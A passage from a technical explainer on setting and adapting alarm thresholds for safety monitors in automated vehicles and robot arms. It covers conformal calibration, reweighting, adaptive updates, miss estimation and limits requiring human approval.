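If the score still ranks cases well, the most reliable remedy is to set the threshold on data from the place, sensors and software that the system will use. Capping the false alarm rate requires only ordinary cases, which a test team can collect in days. For a 1% cap at 95% confidence, the minimum is again 299 independent cases. Capping the miss rate at the same level requires as many independent hazards, which few developers can collect at each new site.

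Raising the threshold to restore the false-alarm rate can therefore increase the miss rate without anyone noticing. When ordinary scores rise by 0.5, the simulated monitor's threshold must rise from 3.09 to 3.59 to bring false alarms back to 0.1%. If hazard scores stay the same, the detection rate falls from 46% to 28%.

A threshold tuned for one version of a perception network can also fail on the next version. Sandireddy tested two fire and smoke detectors with an alarm threshold of 0.5. The first missed 17.3% of the hazards and the second missed 8.4%. To miss only 5%, the first needed a threshold of 0.277 and the second needed 0.420. Using one detector's threshold for the other would not have given a 5% miss rate, even with the same camera and scenes.

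Detecting that an old threshold has failed takes much less data than showing that it works. Suppose the cap is 1% and the developer rejects the threshold if it raises three or more alarms on 60 independent ordinary cases. A threshold that exactly meets the cap would fail this test 2.2% of the time, while one whose rate had risen to 10% would fail it 95% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes at least 299 cases without an alarm, so passing this test isn't enough.

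Developers who must choose a threshold before they can collect data from the target setting can leave a margin by aiming for an error rate well below the cap. *CARE* (2026), a study of software that checks medical summaries for omissions, applied thresholds tuned on one dataset to another, with a 15% cap on the error rate. The error rate stayed within the cap in 19 of 20 cases and was 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had been stricter than necessary on their original data. This margin offset much of the shift but made the thresholds inefficient. In the simulated monitor, aiming for a false alarm rate of 0.1% keeps the actual rate below 1% after a shift of 0.5, but lowers the detection rate from 75% to 46% even if no shift occurs.

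### Setting separate thresholds by condition

Separate thresholds for known conditions, described earlier under conformal calibration, also handle changes in the mix of conditions. If it rains more, the system just uses the rain threshold more often. Each condition needs its own calibration set, so four conditions with a 1% cap require at least 1,196 independent ordinary cases in total for 95% confidence in each threshold. The system must also recognize the condition while driving. Patel and Jung note that the distance to a detected object comes with the detection, while weather requires a rain signal whose own errors count toward the cap.

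A single threshold that meets the cap in every condition needs no rain signal. It also meets the cap for any mix of those conditions, as long as each one looks the same in service as in the calibration data. However, it misses more hazards in the easier conditions. If ordinary scores are 0.5 higher in rain, a threshold that gives 1% false alarms in rain gives 0.24% in dry weather, and the detection rate in dry weather falls from 75% to 57%.

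Neither approach covers a condition that nobody listed. The acoustic warning system described earlier had to train its sound classifier on recordings from a new junction before the same threshold would work there.

### Reweighting for a known shift

A developer who knows how the mix of inputs will change can reuse old data by giving some cases more weight. Each case gets a weight w equal to how common its kind of input will be in service, divided by how common it was in the calibration data. For conformal calibration, the threshold is then the lowest score t for which

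(total weight of calibration cases above t + weight of the new case) / (total weight of all calibration cases + weight of the new case) ≤ α

With equal weights, the weighted conformal rule reduces to the ordinary one. Patel and Jung point out that reweighting restores the guarantee when the distribution of inputs changes, provided that scores for a given kind of input stay the same.

Suppose 10% of 1,000 calibration drives were in rain, and rain will make up 30% of drives in service. To match service, each rainy drive gets a weight of 3 and each dry drive a weight of 0.78. Unequal weights make the threshold less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, or about 690 here. If only ten of the 1,000 drives had been in rain, each would get a weight of 30, and the effective sample size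 would fall to about 105. If none had been in rain, reweighting would be impossible.

A change in prevalence alone is easier to correct. It affects only thresholds such as those set by expected cost, which can be recalculated from just the new prevalence. In the earlier example with a cost ratio of 10,000 to 1, the required likelihood ratio would rise from 0.1 to 10 if hazards fell from 1 in 1,000 cases to 1 in 100,000. The developer still has to estimate the new prevalence, and at 1 in 100,000, a million independent cases would contain only about ten hazards on average.

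Reweighting old recordings can't correct for a new sensor that changes the monitor's scores, because those recordings don't show what the new sensor would have produced. The developer then needs new calibration data or a way to reset the threshold while the system is in use.

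## Resetting thresholds after deployment

A monitor can also reset its threshold using the cases it processes after deployment. Adaptive conformal inference does this in small steps, raising the threshold after each false alarm and lowering it slightly after each ordinary case without an alarm. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed the method to keep prediction ranges reliable while conditions change. They tested it on forecasts of stock-price volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the adaptive ranges stayed reliable during the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed method's ranges did not.

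Their version adjusts the error rate used to calculate the threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, analyze a simpler version that moves the threshold directly. For a monitor with threshold t, a cap α on false alarms and a step size η, the update after each ordinary case is

new t = t + η × (A − α)

where A is 1 if the case triggered an alarm and 0 if it didn't.

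### Ten updates and the long-run bound

With α = 10% and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet case lowers it by 0.005. The table applies the rule to ten ordinary cases, starting from a threshold of 0.700.

| Case | Score | Threshold before | Alarm? | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.700 | No | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.695 | No | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.690 | Yes | 0.735 |
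| 4 | 0.48 | 0.735 | No | 0.730 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.730 | No | 0.725 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.725 | Yes | 0.770 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.770 | No | 0.765 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.765 | No | 0.760 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.760 | No | 0.755 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.755 | No | 0.750 |

A fixed threshold of 0.700 would have produced four false alarms instead of two. Nine quiet cases reverse the threshold change caused by one false alarm, so the threshold stays level only when one in ten ordinary cases triggers an alarm.

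Adding up N updates shows why the false-alarm rate approaches the cap:

false-alarm rate − α = (final threshold − starting threshold) / (η × N)

In the example, the threshold rose by 0.05. Dividing that rise by η × N, which is 0.05 × 10, gives 10 percentage points, the gap between the observed 20% and the 10% cap. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range. Above 1 there are no alarms, so it can only fall, and below 0 every case triggers an alarm, so it can only rise. The gap is therefore at most (1 + η) / (η × N), which is 21/N for these settings. After 1,000 ordinary cases, the false-alarm rate so far must be between 7.9% and 12.1%.

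The bound holds without any assumption about the data, but it covers only the average over the whole history. Twenty ordinary cases in a row could trigger alarms if the threshold started low enough. Like the earlier caps on false alarms, the bound doesn't limit misses.

A low cap makes the rule slow to recover. With a cap of α = 0.1% and the same step size, one false alarm takes 999 quiet cases to cancel, and a threshold that is 0.1 too high takes 2,000 quiet cases to come down. It takes 21,000 ordinary cases to guarantee that the observed rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the cap. At 20 seconds of driving per case, that would be about 117 hours, which a fleet could collect quickly.

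A larger step adapts faster but makes the threshold less stable. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that with any constant step, even in unchanging conditions, the threshold will infinitely often fall so low that every ordinary case triggers an alarm, and infinitely often rise so high that none does. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. If conditions are stable and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold settles at the correct value.

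Smaller steps, though, weaken the protection against change. If η starts at 0.05 and shrinks in proportion to 1/N^0.6, it falls to 0.0008 after 1,000 cases. The bound on the gap then exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest restoring a larger step when conditions seem to have changed, which requires a way to detect the change.

### Streaming Failure Forecasting

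*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, November 2026) applied this rule to monitors of vision-language-action policies. The evidence comes from simulated and recorded robot arms, not road vehicles. A hazard is an episode that will fail, and the relevant score for the threshold is the highest in the episode.

The SFF monitor reads the policy's internal activations through a small network. After each episode, it refits the network's last layer to all the outcomes so far, with a penalty that keeps the layer close to its original version. The threshold changes only after successful episodes, since only those can produce a false alarm. With the settings from the example above, the false-alarm rate after N successes is within 21/N of the 10% target.

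In simulation, each test began with 200 episodes in normal conditions, 60 of which were used to set the first threshold. The conditions then changed without notice every 60 episodes. The changes included dimmer light, recolored objects, a moved camera and a worn gripper.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| SFF, across the sets of tasks | 8.2% to 8.9% |
| Fixed time-varying band from an earlier monitor, SAFE | 8.2% to 23.2% |
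| SFF when light and objects changed together | 19% to 37% |

SAFE also uses a different score, so the first two rows don't isolate the effect of the threshold. A better comparison is with a frozen copy of SFF's network that used the same moving threshold. On one set of tasks, once conditions had settled after a change, SFF and the frozen copy had almost the same false-alarm rate (9.8% and 9.7%), but SFF raised an alarm on 91.5% of failures and the frozen copy on 38.9%. The moving threshold controlled the false alarms, and refitting the score improved detection.

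The high rates in the last row are probably due to a shortage of successes. When light and objects changed together, 45% to 78% of episodes failed. At 78%, a block of 60 episodes contains about 13 successes, too few for the bound to guarantee anything.

Jadhav and colleagues also tried adjusting the threshold after every episode, including failed ones. On the tasks they had used to design SFF, the false-alarm rate fell from 8.2% to 0.5%, and the detection rate fell from 94.1% to 29.4%. Correct alarms now raised the threshold too, so the rule kept the alarm rate across all episodes near 10%. The reported rates fit this explanation if about a third of the episodes failed.

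With rare hazards, the same mistake matters when the cap is close to the prevalence. If 1 case in 10,000 is a hazard and the monitor detects 90% of hazards, it raises correct alarms on 0.009% of cases, which is nine-tenths of a 0.01% cap.

The detection rates need some caution because they count alarms raised at any point in an episode. Failed episodes in the simulator run until a time limit, so a simple timer could have caught every failure on the design tasks with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%. If we count only alarms raised within the length of the shortest successful episode, SFF caught 48% of failures on its main test and the frozen copy 39%.

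In a replay of 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, the average AUROC after a switch to a new task or policy version was 0.656 for SFF and 0.536 for the frozen monitor. In the first ten runs after a switch, both scored 0.53 because SFF had received few outcomes. Before any switch, SFF did slightly worse than the frozen monitor (0.56 against 0.62).

These runs don't test the false-alarm rate. The researchers had only five runs to set each starting threshold, but split conformal calibration needs at least nine successful runs to cap the false-alarm rate at 10%. They used a 50% target instead and reported no false-alarm rate for the real robots.

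### Adapting the predictor as well as the threshold

Hazard labels are usually rare, but a monitor that predicts a distance can check its prediction at every step. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses these checks to adapt a monitor to unfamiliar conditions. The monitor predicts a vehicle's path over the next five steps and calculates the safety margin, the smallest distance to an obstacle minus the required distance. It raises an alarm when the predicted margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error.

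Five steps after making a prediction, the monitor compares the predicted margin with the real one. If the prediction was too optimistic by more than the allowance, adaptive conformal inference increases the allowance. Otherwise, it reduces the allowance slightly. Over time, errors larger than the allowance occur in about 10% of steps. Dangerous steps could make up most of that 10%, so the monitor could still miss more than 10% of collisions.

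A larger allowance causes more false alarms, so Lin and colleagues also improve the predictions through incremental learning. They save the cases with large errors, group similar ones, and train an extra predictor for each group. While the vehicle is moving, the monitor picks the predictor whose training cases most resemble the current situation. Keeping the old predictors prevents new training from erasing what they learned.

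The tests used a simulated model racing car in a hallway and a simulated race car among other vehicles. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the precision.

| Unfamiliar condition | Fixed conformal allowance | Adaptive allowance | Adaptive allowance and incremental learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five LiDAR rays missing | 56%, 85% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Strong LiDAR noise | 90%, 79% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
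| Five other vehicles | 90%, 67% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

With LiDAR noise, the adaptive allowance caught more collisions but reduced precision, which incremental learning restored. With missing rays, adapting the allowance alone caught no more collisions than the fixed method. The extra predictors raised detection to 94% but reduced precision.

The results provide little evidence about perception errors, because Lin and colleagues gave the monitor exact information about the vehicle's state and the obstacles. The LiDAR faults affected only the software that steered the car. If the detector on a road vehicle missed a pedestrian, both the predicted margin and the later check would leave that pedestrian out, so the monitor would record the prediction as correct.

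### Misses that nobody sees

Ordinary cases arrive constantly, so a developer can track false alarms within days. Misses are much harder to count. At one hazard per 10,000 cases, the earlier monitor, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, misses 10 hazards in a million cases. Those 10 are among about 990,000 cases that raised no alarm, so a reviewer picking from them at random would have to check about 99,000 on average to find one miss.

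Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, treat images unlike the training data as the hazards. They note that thresholds set only on familiar images can miss 32% to 91% of unfamiliar ones. They propose having people label every alarm and a random share p of the cases that raise no alarm. Each miss found in that sample counts as 1/p misses, to account for the unchecked cases. The method then raises or lowers the threshold to keep the miss rate under a cap.

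The correction is right on average but very noisy when hazards are rare. In the example, the true miss rate is 10%. With p = 1%, the reviewers would check about 9,900 quiet cases and have a 90% chance of finding none of the 10 misses, which would make the estimated miss rate 0%. If they found one, it would count as 100 misses against 90 detections, and the estimate would be 53%.

To keep its guarantee despite this noise, ASAT starts with an alarm on every case and relaxes the threshold only as evidence accumulates. With a 5% cap on misses, 95% confidence and 100 candidate thresholds, its published formula requires about 27,000 labeled hazards before the threshold can be relaxed at all. At one hazard per 10,000 cases, collecting that many would take about 270 million cases. The guarantee also assumes that conditions stay the same. Yamada and colleagues report that the miss rate can exceed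 the cap while the method adapts to a change.

Targeting the quiet cases most likely to contain misses can make review practical. Suppose half of the 10 misses scored just below the threshold, within the highest-scoring 1% of quiet cases. Checking that 1% would find five misses with the same 9,900 reviews. Hard braking by the driver, or a pedestrian who first appears in the detector's output at close range, can also point to an earlier miss. A smaller random sample is still necessary because these signs won't reveal a hazard that affected neither the scores nor the driving.

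A long-run guarantee can also be too loose for rare hazards. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study systems that get no feedback on their decisions. In a randomly chosen share 1/T^(1/3) of T rounds, the system obtains the true answer instead of making a decision. Its long-run accuracy falls short of the target by at most an amount of the same order as that share. For a million rounds, that means about 10,000 true answers and a shortfall of up to around 1%. If 0.01% of cases are hazards, the system could miss every one and still be well within that margin.

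### When the fallback hides the outcome

Acting on an alarm can remove the evidence of whether the alarm was correct. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger.

The success-only rule can fail if each alarm stops the robot and stopped episodes have no recorded outcome. False alarms then never raise the threshold, while every success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so it keeps falling until the robot stops in almost every episode. Treating every alarm as false prevents this, but correct alarms then raise the threshold, as in the experiment that updated after every episode.

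Jadhav and colleagues partly tested what happens when alarms hide outcomes. In one simulation, half of the alarms stopped the episode, and the part of SFF that learns the score was trained without those episodes' outcomes. The AUROC changed by −0.019 to +0.006. But the threshold was still adjusted using every outcome, so the test doesn't show whether false alarms would have stayed under control if the hidden outcomes had been missing there too.

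The same problem arises in medicine, where an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may prompt a doctor to give antibiotics that prevent the predicted decline. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that checking only untreated patients can mislead, because these patients mostly have low risk scores and because doctors' trust in the alerts changes over time. The check can still work if it compares patients with similar scores and if treatment among those patients doesn't depend on how they would have fared without it. It can also detect a change in performance if the bias from treatment stays constant.

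A driver warning might meet one of these conditions, since drivers ignore some warnings. An automatic fallback treats every case above the threshold, so there are no untreated cases there for comparison.

Simulation can help estimate whether a collision would have occurred if an operator had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. After each takeover, Waymo simulated what its software would have done otherwise, using models of how nearby people would have reacted. The simulations showed contact in 29 cases, less than 0.1% of takeovers, so a developer who counted every takeover as a hazard would have been wrong nearly every time. The researchers describe such simulations as informative but not definitive, because better models of other road users could change the results.

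The choice of hazard definition also affects how much can't be determined after the fallback activates. A reviewer can still check the frames recorded before braking to see whether the detector missed a pedestrian, but can't know whether the miss would have caused a crash.

### Running the monitor silently

Silent testing runs software in the background without letting it control the vehicle, so an alarm does not hide what would have happened without it. *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Storms and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a valid, safe and fast way to test automated vehicles. For a perception monitor, the system records each alarm the monitor would have raised, and reviewers compare it with what followed. During the test, a human driver or an existing safety system has to keep the vehicle safe.

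A developer can also test a new threshold silently while the old one remains active. This works better for lowering a threshold than for raising it. If the active threshold is 0.70 and the candidate is 0.65, cases scoring between them trigger no fallback, so the developer can see what happens without one. If the candidate is 0.75, cases scoring between the two have already triggered the fallback, and someone has to judge from recordings or simulation whether those alarms were necessary.

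Silent testing can't show how drivers or following traffic would respond to an alarm. It also doesn't make misses easier to find, so the reviews of quiet periods have to continue.

### Limits on automatic changes

An adaptive threshold can hide the problem it compensates for. Suppose the simulated monitor has a 1% cap on false alarms, and a camera fault raises the ordinary scores by 1 but leaves the hazard scores unchanged. The rule will eventually move the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.33, which cuts detection from 75% to 37%. Re-tuning by hand had the same side effect in the previous section. An operator watching only the false-alarm rate would see it rise briefly and then return to normal.

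*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a study of document-retrieval software, explains that the output of online conformal prediction doesn't reveal a harmful shift because the threshold adjusts to it. The study adds a separate test that tracks misses and keeps its accumulated evidence when the threshold is reset. In simulations with a harmful drift, this test still raised an alarm after the reset in 92.5% to 95.5% of runs. A perception monitor could use such a test only if reviewers find enough misses for the test to track.

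A simpler safeguard is to limit how far the threshold may move without human approval. With an upper limit of 2.8 in the example, detection couldn't fall below 58% as long as hazard scores stayed the same. False alarms would remain at 3.6%, which would prompt someone to look for the camera fault. A lower limit keeps the threshold from falling so far during a long quiet period that the next change causes a burst of false alarms. The 21/N bound no longer applies once the threshold reaches either limit, because the proof requires the threshold to move freely.

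The threshold's upper limit should be the highest value at which the monitor still meets the developer's minimum acceptable detection rate on a stored set of recorded hazards. Before approving an increase, the developer can rerun the current software on those recordings, provided the sensors haven't changed.

Someone also has to be responsible for the decision to reset a threshold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a threshold, a required response, a deadline and a responsible authority for each condition a robot monitors. It also recommends watching for gradual decline, such as more frequent interventions, even when no single event counts as a failure. For an adaptive threshold, that means recording every change and reviewing the total change since the last approval, because many small changes can add up to one that nobody would have approved at once.
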